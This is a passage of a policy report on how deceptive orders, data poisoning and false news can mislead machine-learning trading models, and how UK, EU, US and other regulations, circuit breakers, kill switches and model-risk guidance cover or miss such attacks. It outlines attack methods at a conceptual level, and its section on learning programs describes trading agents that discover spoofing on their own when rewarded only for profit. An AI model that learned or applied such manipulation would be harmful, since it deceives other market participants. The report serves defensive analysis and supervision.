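Breeden's letter of 1 April is the fullest defence of the Bank's record. It cites a 2022 discussion paper on how existing rules apply to AI. Many firms responded to the paper that they saw no regulatory barriers to safe adoption. In 2023, the Bank issued principles for how banks should manage the risks of their models, with AI in mind. Since then it has surveyed firms, set up the AI Consortium with the FCA, and begun simulating how AI trading agents might herd. An industry taskforce it supports has published guidance on AI risks and two severe cyberattack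 scenarios for firms to practise on.

This work is considerably more than waiting, so the Bank had a good answer to the general charge. But much of it consists of finding out how firms use AI, and the two scenarios are about attackers who use AI as a weapon, not attackers who deceive a firm's AI. The letter does not mention adversarial perturbations or data poisoning, and it gives no sign that anyone at the Bank was working on the deception of price-prediction models.

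Supervisors have reasons to wait. Nobody has documented such an attack on a real trading firm, and rules written too early might impose costs on firms without making anyone safer. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (April 2025) stresses how uncertain the future use of advanced AI is. But a supervisor who waits for evidence needs a way to notice it, and it may not show up in daily profits.

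The committee was also right that the Treasury had been slow to designate critical third parties. Breeden acknowledged that it had not yet named any, though the Treasury has since designated the four technology companies mentioned earlier.

### Which documents mention the attacks

The Bank has shown elsewhere that it knows about data poisoning. Treasury Today's *Bank of England highlights AI risks* (2025) lists it among the dangers in the April 2025 paper, along with market manipulation. A comparison of several documents shows how unevenly these attacks appear in the authorities' discussions of AI:

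| Document | What it mentions | What it proposes or promises |
|---|---|---|
| Hall's speech, May 2024 | Adversarial perturbations | Adversarial training, loss limits and a kill switch |
| Bank of England paper, April 2025 | Data poisoning | Stress tests and scenario analysis for AI in general |
| Treasury Committee hearing, October 2025 | Adversarial tests and rogue data | Tests that search for a model's failures |
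| Bank of England, Consortium minutes, February 2026 | Shared attack surfaces | Special controls for some high-risk systems; wargames |
| Breeden's letter, April 2026 | Neither kind of attack | More monitoring, scenario analysis and simulations |
| Bank of England, Consortium minutes, June 2026 | Adversarial testing | Wargames that include unexpected data; comparisons across firms |
| AFM publications, 2026 | Data poisoning and evasion attacks | Firms to understand the risks of machine learning; review of validation reports |

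The Consortium's minutes record its members' opinions, not the Bank's policy. The June minutes mention adversarial testing in connection with generative AI, so members may have been thinking more of misleading text than of misleading orders.

None of the UK documents in the table reports a test of what supervisors know about these attacks. An authority could run a simple one by giving its supervisors a realistic validation report that covers accuracy and random noise but not adversarial perturbations, and counting how many object to the omission.

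Claims that the finance industry neglects the threat also need better evidence. In *Money, markets and machine learning*, a 2023 opinion article in The Hill, Joshua Steier and Sai Prathyush Katragadda of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, call adversarial attacks on trading models an underappreciated threat. They say firms have often built defences only after an attack. The article cites no survey or interviews to show how familiar firms are with the threat, gives no example of a firm reacting to an attack, and does not discuss regulators.

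Its main evidence is a study by researchers from the University of Illinois, IBM and elsewhere, in which attacks on financial forecasting models led to losses of 23% to 32%. This appears to be the experiment with altered tweets described earlier. The study is evidence that models can fail, but not that people in finance are unaware of it. Steier and Katragadda recommend rigorous testing and red teams (groups that simulate attacks to find weaknesses), which is sensible advice whether or not firms already know about the threat.

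### Building the missing capacity

Both UK authorities are trying to improve their staff's knowledge of AI. Rusu said that every FCA employee had received AI training, that senior leaders were attending intensive courses and that Rusu's team had doubled in four years. The FCA has also given all its staff Microsoft's Copilot assistant. Staff who use it to summarise documents may learn how language models fail, but this will not show them how a sequence of orders can mislead a price-prediction model.

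Hiring specialists is difficult because banks and technology companies want the same people. The AI Consortium's June minutes describe the concentration of AI talent as a possible systemic problem and suggest short, intensive training programmes. They also note that the sector needs people to govern and oversee AI systems as well as engineers to build them.

The FCA learns about new systems by helping firms test them. Its Supercharged Sandbox gives firms artificial data and computing tools to develop ideas, while AI Live Testing is for firms that are ready to use AI in real markets. The FCA runs Live Testing with a technical partner, Advai. By the October 2025 hearing, more than 132 firms had applied to the sandbox and about 50 to Live Testing. Rusu said the FCA accepts about 30% of applicants.

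So far, these projects have taught the FCA more about consumer finance than about trading. The first Live Testing group included NatWest, Monzo and Santander, and many of the systems were for retail services such as financial advice, according to Credit Connect's *FCA launches new AI testing initiative*. QA Financial's *Barclays, UBS and Lloyds join FCA’s live AI testing push in UK* reports that a second group began in April 2026 and will finish at the end of the year. The FCA plans to publish an evaluation in early 2027. Its *AI in financial services* (2026), published in October, gives examples of good and poor practice from its supervision and testing. Another FCA review that year was about retail finance, as Computer Weekly's *UK regulator publishes ‘landmark’ AI review* (2026) reports.

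Firms choose whether to apply for testing. Rusu did not expect participants to object to showing the FCA how their systems work, but the example discussed was a customer-service chatbot. A high-frequency trading firm has much more to lose if details of its model leak, and less to gain from regulatory help because it does not sell the model.

The AI Consortium has a similar gap. The lists of those who attended or sent apologies include no specialist high-frequency trading firm. Its members come from banks such as Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan, which have large trading businesses, and from Bloomberg and the London Stock Exchange Group, which supply market data. The Consortium planned to publish its final conclusions later in 2026 and then begin a second phase, which would be an opportunity to invite a high-frequency trading firm.

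The Bank is also working with the AI Security Institute, a UK government body that studies the dangers of advanced AI. Breeden says the work is about risks to financial stability from the most capable AI agents. The institute's experience of testing such systems could help supervisors assess trading agents that read news. It may be less useful for a small model that reads only an order book, because the hard part there is knowing which orders a real trader could place and what they would cost.

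Another new group, which the Bank launched in July 2026, shares experience of using advanced AI for cyber defence. Its members are systemically important banks and market infrastructures, along with public authorities, according to the Bank of England's *Frontier AI Information Sharing Forum (FAISF)*. They might discover a break-in that altered a data feed, but cyber specialists may never see deceptive orders on an exchange, because those involve no break-in.

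A joint team from the Bank and the FCA could study these attacks without waiting for trading firms to volunteer. It could train its own models on UK market data, repeat Goldblum's experiments on them, and then try to detect the attacks from the records that the FCA can obtain. This would train the staff involved and help them learn what other data they need, and no firm would have to reveal its model. However, the exercise would not show how vulnerable any real firm is.

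## What existing trading rules and safeguards catch and miss

Most of the trading rules that supervisors enforce are older than the published attacks on price-prediction models. To see how well the rules cover such attacks, suppose a trader offers shares at €10.01 in the small order book described earlier. The trader also runs an optimiser, a program that searches for the orders that will most increase the chance of a price rise forecast by other firms' models. It selects an order to buy 600 shares at €9.98. Once the trader places that order, the forecasts go from 50% to about 60%. The other firms buy the trader's shares, and the trader cancels the buy order.

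### Deceptive orders and genuine ones

In the US, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 banned spoofing, which it defines as bidding or offering with the intent to cancel before the order trades. The trader in the example did this. The definition applies to orders of any size, whether they mislead a person or a program.

The Dodd-Frank ban on spoofing applies to futures and other derivatives that the Commodity Futures Trading Commission supervises, but not to shares. For shares, the SEC relies on older laws against deceptive schemes and against trading that moves a price in order to induce others to trade. The SEC has used these laws against spoofers, so the difference matters little when traders clearly planned to cancel their orders.

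It is harder to prove that a trader planned to cancel orders before they traded. In 2015, a Chicago jury convicted the trader Michael Coscia in the first criminal trial under the spoofing ban. About 36% of his small orders on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange traded, compared with fewer than 0.1% of his large ones, and a programmer testified that Coscia wanted the large orders to act as decoys. The orders in Goldblum's attack on the Ford model made up only about 0.4% of the order book, so an investigator might find no contrast between large and small orders.

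An optimiser's code can also be evidence of the trader's purpose, because it has to contain a formula for what is being optimised. If that formula rewards errors in other firms' forecasts, it is better evidence than most emails would be. But an investigator needs a reason to demand the code, and a trader who places a few small orders a day may never provide one.

The EU's Market Abuse Regulation, which the UK kept after leaving the EU, bans orders that give, or are likely to give, false or misleading signals about supply, demand or price, unless the trader can show a legitimate reason and an accepted market practice. Because the test is an order's actual or likely effect, a regulator can fine the trader without proving a plan to cancel. Criminal cases require more than a misleading effect. EU law requires member states to criminalise serious manipulation when it is intentional, and the main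 UK offence requires an intention to create a false impression.

Now suppose the trader is willing to buy the 600 shares at €9.98 and leaves the order in the book, although the optimiser chose the order's price and size to mislead the models. This is not spoofing, because the trader does not intend to cancel the order. The US has broader rules against deceptive schemes, but the trader can reply that the order was genuine. US courts have disagreed about whether a genuine trade can count as manipulation solely because of the trader's purpose.

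A European regulator would have a similar difficulty. The order truthfully shows that someone wants 600 shares at €9.98, and the error came from a weakness in the models. The regulator could argue that the order still gave a misleading signal about the price, or that the trader used some other form of deception, which the regulation also bans. It is uncertain whether a court would agree.

A ban on every order that takes other firms' models into account would be too broad, because it would cover much of ordinary trading. Traders constantly consider how others will react to them. A fund that splits a large purchase into small orders, so that other firms will not notice it and raise their prices, is also influencing forecasts, but few people would call that abuse.

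The law is clearer about breaking into a system to alter a data feed, which is a crime under computer intrusion laws such as the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and the UK's Computer Misuse Act, even if no price moves. These laws apply less clearly if a dishonest broker alters the data on its own system, but the broker would then be defrauding its clients.

No new law is needed for false news either, because the Market Abuse Regulation already bans spreading false information that gives misleading signals if the person spreading it knew, or should have known, that it was false. The ban applies whether the reader is an investor or an investor's trading agent.

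### Programs that learn to manipulate

A learning program might also discover the tactic without instruction. Suppose its owner rewards it only for profit, and after many trials it finds that placing and cancelling orders at €9.98 makes money. This is plausible, since Goldblum's optimiser produced patterns that looked like spoofing although nobody had programmed them in. The program's formula would contain nothing suspicious, unlike that of an optimiser built to mislead other models.

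In *Machine Learning, Market Manipulation, and Collusion on Capital Markets*, Azzutti and Stiehl argue that self-learning trading agents could discover both old and new forms of market abuse on their own. Laws that depend on intent and causation might then fail, because no human intended the manipulation, and if nobody can explain the program's decisions, it is hard to establish what caused the harm.

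Azzutti, Ringe and Stiehl go further in *The Regulation of AI Trading from an AI Life Cycle Perspective*, calling existing requirements obsolete and "perilously inadequate" for the added complexity of AI. That seems too sweeping for the EU and the UK, where a regulator can fine a firm for misleading signals that nobody intended. The criticism fits the Dodd-Frank spoofing ban better. Even there, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission can penalise a registered firm for poor supervision of its systems. A firm that notices its system sending misleading signals and lets it continue would also find it much harder to deny intent.

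The danger also depends on whether a learned model chooses orders or only makes forecasts. In the Dutch sample of high-frequency firms, learned models made the forecasts and fixed rules chose the orders. Such models cannot learn to place and cancel orders. Azzutti and Stiehl acknowledge that most algorithmic trading still combines human and machine decisions. The legal gap will matter more if firms start letting learned models choose orders.

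EU rules require trading firms to use automated systems to monitor their own orders for signs of manipulation. This monitoring could catch a program that has learned ordinary spoofing, but is less likely to catch a tactic that no human has used before.

### What trading firms must test

Manipulation law punishes attackers, but other rules require firms to control their own trading systems. In the EU, the main law is the second Markets in Financial Instruments Directive (MiFID II). A more detailed regulation, RTS 6, sets out what algorithmic trading firms must do.

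Before a firm uses a new algorithm or substantially changes an old one, it must test that the algorithm behaves as intended, does not contribute to disorderly trading, and keeps working in stressed markets. It must run these tests outside the live market, then introduce the algorithm with limits, such as on the size and number of its orders. The firm also reviews its systems every year and writes a validation report.

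The yearly review includes a stress test at twice the highest number of messages and twice the highest trading volume of the previous six months. If a firm's systems handled 5 million messages at their busiest, they must be able to handle 10 million. The test would reveal a computer that freezes under heavy traffic, but it has little to do with adversarial perturbations, since the order for 600 shares in the earlier example adds only one message.

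RTS 6 also requires annual penetration tests, in which testers try to break into the firm's systems. These might reveal a way to alter a data feed, but someone can place deceptive orders on an exchange without breaking in. None of the testing requirements mentions deceptive inputs. A firm that has never considered decoys can therefore carry out every test that RTS 6 specifically describes, although a supervisor could argue that a model that buys because of a decoy is behaving in an unintended way. The UK kept RTS 6 almost unchanged when it left the EU, so its rules have the same gap.

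In the US, the SEC's market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, applies to brokers that connect directly to exchanges or give their customers a connection. They must automatically reject orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits, or whose price or size suggests a mistake. They must review these controls every year, and their chief executive must certify them. The rule does not require any test of the model behind an order.

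Such controls guard against accidents like the one at the broker Knight Capital in August 2012. While processing 212 customer orders, Knight's faulty software sent more than 4 million orders in 45 minutes, which cost the firm over $460 million. The SEC later fined Knight $12 million for breaking the market access rule.

Order limits would also reduce the damage from a successful attack, even if nobody recognised it. But each firm sets its own limits. If ten misled firms each sell 100 shares, every order may pass its firm's checks, although the ten orders together would use up most of the buy orders in the small order book.

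### The AI Act and its list of high-risk uses

Unlike the trading rules, the EU's AI Act mentions these attacks directly. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure. Where appropriate, their providers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning and adversarial examples ("inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake").

Price-prediction models do not appear to be high-risk under the EU AI Act. A system can be high-risk because it is part of a product covered by EU safety law, such as a medical device, or because its use is listed in Annex III of the Act. The financial uses listed are assessing people's creditworthiness and assessing risks and prices for their life and health insurance. The European Commission can add uses, but only in areas the list already covers and for systems that could harm health, safety or fundamental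 rights. Adding share trading would probably require a new law.

Even if Article 15 did apply, it might not settle whether firms must protect their systems against deceptive orders. Its general duty is to resist "unauthorised third parties" who exploit a system's weaknesses. A hacker who alters a data feed is clearly unauthorised, but an exchange authorises its members to place orders. A firm could therefore argue that the duty doesn't cover a member's deceptive order, though the article explicitly mentions adversarial examples, which would weaken that argument.

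The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them in an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. They will now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains. An explicit requirement on adversarial examples will therefore apply to a bank's credit-scoring model from late 2027, but not to its trading models.

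Under separate rules, companies that develop the most powerful general-purpose models must test them adversarially. Trading agents that run on these models might benefit, but the tests are meant to find large-scale dangers from the model itself and would not necessarily show whether a fake headline can make an agent sell.

In *AI Governance in Algorithmic Trading*, Azzutti (2024) compared the EU AI Act's high-risk duties with those in MiFID II and found the Act's potentially better. Azzutti proposes copying the Act's approach into trading law, so that the riskiest uses of AI in trading would carry the strictest duties. Trading firms might then have to consider deceptive inputs explicitly.

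In June 2026, the FCA's chief executive said that "legislation will never keep up" and that traditional rule-making would no longer work in some areas, according to Berchem's *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services*. This objection applies more strongly to rules about particular techniques than to a general duty to test models against deliberate deception. Such a duty could let each firm choose its methods, and would not need rewriting whenever researchers published a new attack.

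### Data feeds and critical suppliers

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to financial firms since January 2025. It requires them to protect their systems, keep their data authentic and intact, and report major technology incidents. Firms selected by authorities must also undergo a test at least every three years in which specialists imitate a real attacker.

These duties clearly cover an altered data feed, but probably not deceptive orders, because the exchange's data remain accurate and nobody has compromised a system. A firm could therefore comply fully with DORA and still have a model that responds badly to a genuine order.

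DORA also lets EU authorities oversee technology companies that many financial firms depend on. In November 2025, they designated 19 such companies, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and the London Stock Exchange Group, according to Insurance Journal's *UK Regulators Agree Deal to Coordinate With EU on Critical Third-Party Tech* (2026). British and European regulators agreed in January 2026 to cooperate on this oversight.

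The UK's similar regime for critical third parties covered four cloud providers from July 2026. On 17 November, the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*). BlackRock, an investment manager, is on the list because it also supplies other institutions with investment software through its Aladdin platform.

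Bloomberg's designation is the most relevant to adversarial risk. Bloomberg distributes prices and news to a large share of the industry, so an attacker who corrupted its feed could mislead many firms at once. The Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the FCA now jointly oversee the resilience of Bloomberg's critical services, but not the whole company.

A supplier must identify and manage risks to its critical services and keep regulators and customers informed during major incidents, according to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026). These duties should help against false data but would not help against deceptive orders, because a feed that accurately relays a deceptive order is working properly.

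None of the nine UK companies is a specialist AI developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic. If many investors' trading agents depended on one such developer's model, the regime would not cover that developer until the Treasury designated it. Wraight notes that the law does not limit the number of designations, though the government expects the number to stay small.

### Circuit breakers

A circuit breaker halts trading when a price moves too far too fast, whatever the cause, so nobody has to identify an attacker or understand a model first. The halt gives buyers time to arrive and lets people check whether a fall reflects real news.

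US exchanges introduced price limits for individual shares after the flash crash of 2010. For most of the day, the price of a large company's shares must stay within 5% of its average over the previous five minutes. If the price stays at the limit for 15 seconds, trading pauses for five minutes. A separate rule halts the whole share market for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below its previous close. EU exchanges must also be able to halt trading, but they set their own thresholds.

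An attacker who wants to make money from small price movements would never reach these limits. A larger fall can also avoid the limit on individual shares if it is gradual, because the limit is measured against the average price over the past five minutes, which falls too. If a share starts at $10 and loses 10 cents a minute, that average stays about 25 cents above the current price, a gap of less than 3%. The share can fall to $9 in ten minutes without triggering a trading pause.

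The market-wide rule does not have this weakness because it compares prices with the previous day's close, but its threshold is high. In the earlier example, an initial shock of 0.5% grew to 5% because each fall triggered further sales almost as large. If the S&P 500 fell 5% in this way on a day when it had not already fallen, the rule would not halt trading.

A circuit breaker can also increase selling. In January 2016, China introduced a rule that paused share trading for 15 minutes if the market fell 5% and closed it for the day if the fall reached 7%. Many observers thought investors rushed to sell as prices neared the thresholds because they feared being unable to sell later. The market closed early on two of the first four days, and the authorities then suspended the rule.

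Pausing trading in individual shares can distort the prices of funds that hold them. On 24 August 2015, US exchanges paused trading in individual shares and funds nearly 1,300 times. Market makers value a fund using the prices of the shares it holds, so they could not price funds reliably when many of those shares had stopped trading. Some funds traded far below the value of their holdings.

A trading pause also does not correct a misled model. The model may make the same error if the deceptive orders are still in the book when trading resumes, or if the attacker places them again. Firms benefit from the pause only if they use it to find out why their programs were selling.

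### Kill switches

A kill switch stops one firm's trading system rather than the whole market. RTS 6 requires every firm that trades by algorithm to be able to cancel all its waiting orders immediately. Firms must also monitor their trading in real time, with alerts within five seconds of a problem. A system that sends 100 orders a second could send 500 before anyone receives the alert.

Somebody also has to realise that something is wrong before they can use the switch. Knight Capital's software was losing millions of dollars a minute, yet the firm took 45 minutes to stop it. The firm in the earlier example, which lost €2,000 in an attack on a day when it expected to earn €10,000, would have no obvious reason to use its switch. A switch also cancels only waiting orders, so it does not reverse completed trades or sell the shares that a misled model has already bought.

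In 2026, the Bank of England began to discuss market-wide safeguards against faulty AI models. In *Agents of change*, a speech on 30 June, deputy governor Breeden (2026) described experiments with the Bundesbank and the Bank for International Settlements that simulate herding among AI agents. Breeden said this work could explore whether markets need a safeguard, modelled on a circuit breaker or a kill switch, to restrict or halt all trading when such models set off a crash, but did not propose a rule.

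Seers (2026), reporting on the speech for Reuters, saw it as a possible change of approach after years of the Bank insisting that existing rules were sufficient. The Bank had long favoured technology-neutral regulation, which sets required outcomes without special provisions for a technology such as AI. In *Engaging with the machine* (2024), Breeden saw no need yet to change that approach for individual firms. By June 2026, the deputy governor said the Bank must keep asking whether the approach was still enough, because its rules "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents". In September, the Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, called for an AI kill switch before regulation arrives (Popowicz, 2026, *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation*).

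A switch that stopped only AI trading would be hard to build, because exchanges do not know which orders depend on learned models. EU exchanges require their members to mark orders that come from algorithms, but the mark does not show whether a neural network or a simple fixed rule produced them. An exchange could stop every algorithm, but this would also remove most market makers. If algorithms had placed the orders for 900 of the 1,200 shares that buyers want in the small order book, stopping them would leave buyers for only 300 shares when people needed to sell.

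A full halt avoids this imbalance because buyers and sellers stop together. But investors then cannot sell, and someone who owes money to a lender that day may have to sell other assets in a market that is still open. An automatic switch might also attract attackers who want to disrupt trading, since they would only need to trigger it.

### How the rules apply to each attack

Circuit breakers apply to every attack in this table, but only once a price has moved far enough to trigger them.

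| Attack | Is it illegal? | What must firms do about it? | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orders that mislead models, which the trader plans to cancel | Yes, in the US, EU and UK | Limit their own orders; no explicit test for deceptive inputs | Small orders are hard to spot, and US law requires proof of intent |
| Orders that mislead models but are meant to trade | Unclear | The same | The orders are genuine, so the case depends on the trader's purpose or on a disputed "misleading signal" |
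| Deceptive orders by a program that learned the tactic itself | In the EU and UK, yes if they give misleading signals; in the US, doubtful under the spoofing ban | In the EU and UK, monitor their own orders for manipulation | Possibly nobody intended the tactic or noticed it |
| Altered data feed | Yes, as computer crime or fraud | Protect systems and data, under DORA and RTS 6 in the EU | The duties cover the security of the data, not how a model reacts to false data |
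| False news | Yes, if the sender knew it was false | No explicit duty to make trading agents check reports | The sender may be anonymous or abroad |
| Data poisoning through deceptive orders | The same as for other deceptive orders | No explicit test for trading models | The AI Act's protection covers only high-risk systems, and only from December 2027 |

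## Adding adversarial tests to model risk management

Trading rules do not explicitly require firms to test how their models respond to deceptive orders. But large banks could include such a test in model risk management, their existing procedures for listing, testing, approving and monitoring the models they rely on. US bank regulators described model risk management in 2011 in guidance known as SR 11-7, and other countries have issued their own versions. One of the most detailed is *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023), known as SS1/23, from the UK's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA).

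To see where an adversarial test would fit, suppose a bank's trading desk builds a model that uses one share's order book to forecast whether the price will be higher or lower in ten seconds. Fixed rules turn the forecasts into orders. The model and all its figures are invented.

### Listing, rating and building the model

The bank first enters the model in its inventory, a list of the models it uses, is building or has retired. The entry covers the model's purpose, assumptions, known weaknesses and past test results, and names the people responsible for checking it. The PRA wants one inventory for the whole firm, so that the bank can see which models depend on each other.

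To prepare for an adversarial test, the bank would also record who outside the bank can change each input, and how much money or effort that would take. Anyone with access to the market can change the number of shares waiting at €9.98, but changing a stored closing price from last year would require a break-in. The bank should also note which models share code that calculates their features, since one perturbation may cause errors in all of them. Many banks are still working on basics such as inventories, monitoring and validation. Oliver Wyman (2025), a consultancy, reported gaps in all three after discussing AI with heads of model risk management from ten banks and building societies.

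Next, the bank gives the model a risk tier, which determines how thoroughly and how often it checks the model. Under SS1/23, the tier depends on the model's complexity and its materiality, meaning how much money and which decisions rely on the model. Neither measures how easy the model is to attack. A linear model may get a low complexity rating, yet an attacker who knows its weights can calculate the most damaging changes to its inputs with one formula. The bank could therefore add a rating for how easily outsiders can change the model's inputs.

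Some tiers are wrong for simpler reasons. The PRA discussed AI models with 21 firms at two roundtables in October 2025. Its slides, *Model Risk Management AI and ML Roundtable* (2025), give the example of a policy that rates every AI model as at least medium complexity, while the inventory lists some as low. The PRA also warned that using identical techniques in many portfolios can create more risk than any single model's rating reflects.

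Developers then build and test the model. The PRA expects them to test it on past data from a variety of market conditions and on plausible future scenarios, and to compare it with alternative models where practicable. It also expects them to check how the output changes over a range of inputs, known as sensitivity analysis. This helps establish the conditions in which the model performs acceptably.

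Sensitivity analysis comes closest to an adversarial test, but its result depends on which changes the developers try. In the earlier model with 1,000 features, changing one feature by 0.01 moves the forecast only from 50% to 50.025%, so a developer who tries one feature at a time will conclude that the model is stable. An adversarial test searches for the most damaging combination of changes, which moves the forecast to 73%.

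### Why backtesting misses the problem

Much of the evidence that a trading model works comes from backtesting, in which developers run the model on past data and compare its forecasts with what happened. Backtesting estimates how often the model will be right if the future resembles the past, but an attacker creates situations that may have been very rare in the past.

Suppose a certain pattern of small orders always makes the desk's model fail, and this pattern occurred by chance in 5 of the 1 million moments in the backtest. Those five errors lower the measured accuracy by 0.0005 percentage points, which nobody would notice. An attacker who discovers the pattern could create it hundreds of times a day.

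Developers usually test a model on data held back from training. This shows whether the model has merely memorised its training data, but the held-back data comes from the same market, so the pattern is just as rare there. In its slides, the PRA makes a similar point about samples that do not represent the conditions a model will face. It adds that firms frequently test models on clean data and then use them in "noisy, adversarial, or dynamic environments", which can make the test results too optimistic.

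A backtest of the desk's new model cannot include an attack designed for that model, because nobody could have designed one before the model existed. Past data may contain some real attacks, since spoofers have been active in many markets, but those spoofers were trying to mislead the traders and programs of the time.

### Measuring the worst case

The model next goes to validators who did not build it and have no stake in its approval. They review its design and data, check the developers' tests and run more of their own. An adversarial test would give them two further measures, robust accuracy and worst-case loss.

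Both depend on a budget, which limits what the attacker may do. In this example, the attacker may add or remove up to 1% of the displayed order size. The small order book described earlier displays 2,400 shares, so the budget there would be 24 shares. Let *D* be the set of all changes within the budget, including no change at all. If *x* is the original input and *f*(*x* + *d*) is the model's forecast after a change *d*, then

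robust accuracy = share of cases in which *f*(*x* + *d*) is right for every *d* in *D*

worst-case loss in one case = largest loss from trading on *f*(*x* + *d*), for any *d* in *D*.

The validators test the model on 100 past cases. With unchanged inputs, it is right in 55, compared with the 50 expected from a coin toss. When the inputs may change by 1% of displayed order size, it is right in only 41, because in 14 of the original 55 at least one permitted change makes it wrong.

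The bank should not expect its accuracy to fall to 41% in practice, because that figure assumes an attacker who is present at every trade, knows the model, and finds the best change in time. It also assumes the attacker can remove other people's orders, which no trader can do. The validators should therefore run a second test using only orders that a real trader could place and that are prepared in advance as a universal perturbation. The first test shows how bad an attack could be if the model leaked, and the second is closer to what an outsider could achieve.

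A hundred cases are also too few. Each of the two percentages has a standard error of about five points, so the validators could not be confident that the model beats a coin toss even when it is not under attack. With 10,000 cases, the standard error would be half a point.

Robust accuracy treats all errors alike, so the validators also need the worst-case loss. Suppose the bank trades 1,000 shares each time, and the price usually moves by one cent. The bank then gains €10 when the forecast is right and loses €10 when it is wrong. With 41 forecasts right and 59 wrong, it loses €180 over the 100 trades. If 4 of the 59 errors come just before moves of 10 cents, they cost €100 each and the total loss triples to €540, although robust accuracy is still 41%.

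The search for damaging changes may also miss some. Validators can calculate the worst case exactly for a linear model if the attacker can change each input separately, but for a neural network they usually have to rely on a search, so the true robust accuracy may be lower than 41%. Formal verification can sometimes prove that no permitted change will alter a forecast, but it takes a lot of computation for large networks.

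Test results also depend on the attacker's budget, which is the share of displayed order size the attacker can change. If accuracy falls steadily as the budget grows, the model does no better than a coin toss once the budget reaches about 0.36%. In Goldblum's experiment, orders of about that relative size against the MLP for Ford required about $24,000 in capital. Validators should report results for several budgets and estimate what each would cost an attacker, because a single result could reflect an unrealistically large or small budget.

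### From a test result to a trading limit

The people who approve models can accept the desk's model, reject it, or restrict its use. The worst-case result helps them choose a restriction. Suppose the model makes 1,000 trades an hour, each of 1,000 shares, and the bank gains or loses one cent per share:

| | Right | Wrong | Result per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 550 | 450 | €1,000 profit |
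| Attack on every trade | 410 | 590 | €1,800 loss |

The bank is willing to lose €5,000 before someone stops the model. The validators estimate that staff might take four hours to notice an attack, and the average loss in that time would be €7,200. Cutting each trade to 694 shares would reduce the average loss to €5,000, but the actual loss could still be larger. If the trades are independent, a limit of 590 shares keeps the loss below €5,000 even when it is two standard deviations above average.

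The limit costs the desk €410 an hour in normal conditions, because smaller trades reduce its expected profit proportionally. This gives the desk a financial reason to detect attacks quickly. If better monitoring let staff notice the attack within two hours, the desk could trade 1,000 shares at a time and still meet the same standard.

The bank also needs a limit on its total holding, because an attacker might push every forecast in the same direction. Both limits work whether or not anyone recognises the attack, and reduce losses from ordinary errors too. But how well they work depends on the estimates used to set them. If staff needed eight hours to notice the attack instead of four, the average loss at 590 shares would be about €8,500.

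### Monitoring and withdrawal

Once the model is in use, the bank compares its performance with set thresholds and repeats some of the earlier tests. At the roundtables, the PRA said checks every six months may be too infrequent for models that adjust themselves. It suggested setting numerical triggers for a new validation and keeping fallback models that the bank has already approved. In extreme cases, the bank might need a kill switch.

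An adversarial testing programme would repeat the attack whenever the model changes and separately track the trades that follow unusual orders. The earlier comparison showed that an attack can show up in these trades even when daily profit looks normal.

The bank also has to test its fallback model against the same attacks. If the fallback uses the same data and features, deceptive orders may mislead it too, in which case switching models will not help. A fallback that ignores waiting orders and uses only completed trades would be harder to fool, because the attacker would have to trade to change its inputs, but it might be less accurate in normal conditions.

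In SS1/23, the PRA expects banks to keep a record of withdrawn models in their inventories, and notes that the reasons for a model's retirement can help developers improve later ones. Attackers can also use a retired model, because a perturbation made against it may transfer to its replacement. The bank should therefore protect the old weights as carefully as the new ones and test the replacement against attacks that worked on the old model.

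### What the guidance asks for

None of the main guidance documents sets out a procedure like this one.

| Guidance | Status in December 2026 | Main firms covered | Most relevant content |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK: SS1/23 | In effect since May 2024 | Banks, building societies and large investment firms that may use their own models to calculate capital requirements | Sensitivity analysis and independent validation |
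| US: SR 26-2, which replaced SR 11-7 | In effect since April 2026; not binding | Banks with assets above $30 billion | Testing, validation and the combined risk of related models |
| Canada: E-23 | Final version published in September 2025; takes effect in May 2027 | Banks, insurers and other federally regulated institutions | Principles for managing models, including AI |
| Singapore: AI risk guidelines | Final version published in October 2026; takes effect in stages in October 2027 and October 2028 | All financial institutions | Controls over the whole life of an AI system |

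The principles on testing and validation in SS1/23 never mention adversarial attacks. A supervisor could argue that their call for sensitivity analysis includes such attacks, but a bank could satisfy it by changing one input at a time. In its slides, the PRA acknowledges that models may operate in adversarial environments but does not propose an adversarial test.

The old US guidance, SR 11-7, came closer to recommending adversarial tests than its replacement does. It advised banks to check how small changes in inputs affect a model's output, and warned that unexpectedly large effects can indicate an unstable model. Attackers exploit this weakness, though the guidance was not about them. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other bank regulators, mentions neither sensitivity analysis nor adversarial attacks. Its examples of tests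 include backtesting and trying a model on data from a later period.

The US regulators also say that they will not criticise a bank merely for departing from the new guidance, though they can still act if poor model risk management leads to unsafe practices. In the guidance, they ask banks to consider the combined risk of models that rely on common data, assumptions or methods. A bank could use this as a reason to test whether one perturbation causes errors in several of its models.

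Canada's E-23 comes from the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, which supervises banks and insurers. It covers models from design to decommissioning but sets principles instead of listing required tests, so each institution must decide which tests each of its models needs.

Singapore's central bank and financial regulator, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), has mentioned adversarial testing most directly. MAS's December 2024 review of AI models covered adversarial simulations, sensitivity analysis and stress tests, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted MAS artificial intelligence model risk management observations for financial institutions*. The review offered observations on risk management, and the simulations were meant to check fairness as well as resilience, so they may have had little to do with deceptive orders.

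The final Singapore guidelines are based on principles and let institutions adapt their controls to their risks (Tan, 2026, *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*). The requirements on oversight and risk management systems take effect first. Those on controls over an AI system's life, where an adversarial test would fit best, take effect in October 2028, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*.

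### Vendor models, learning models and AI agents

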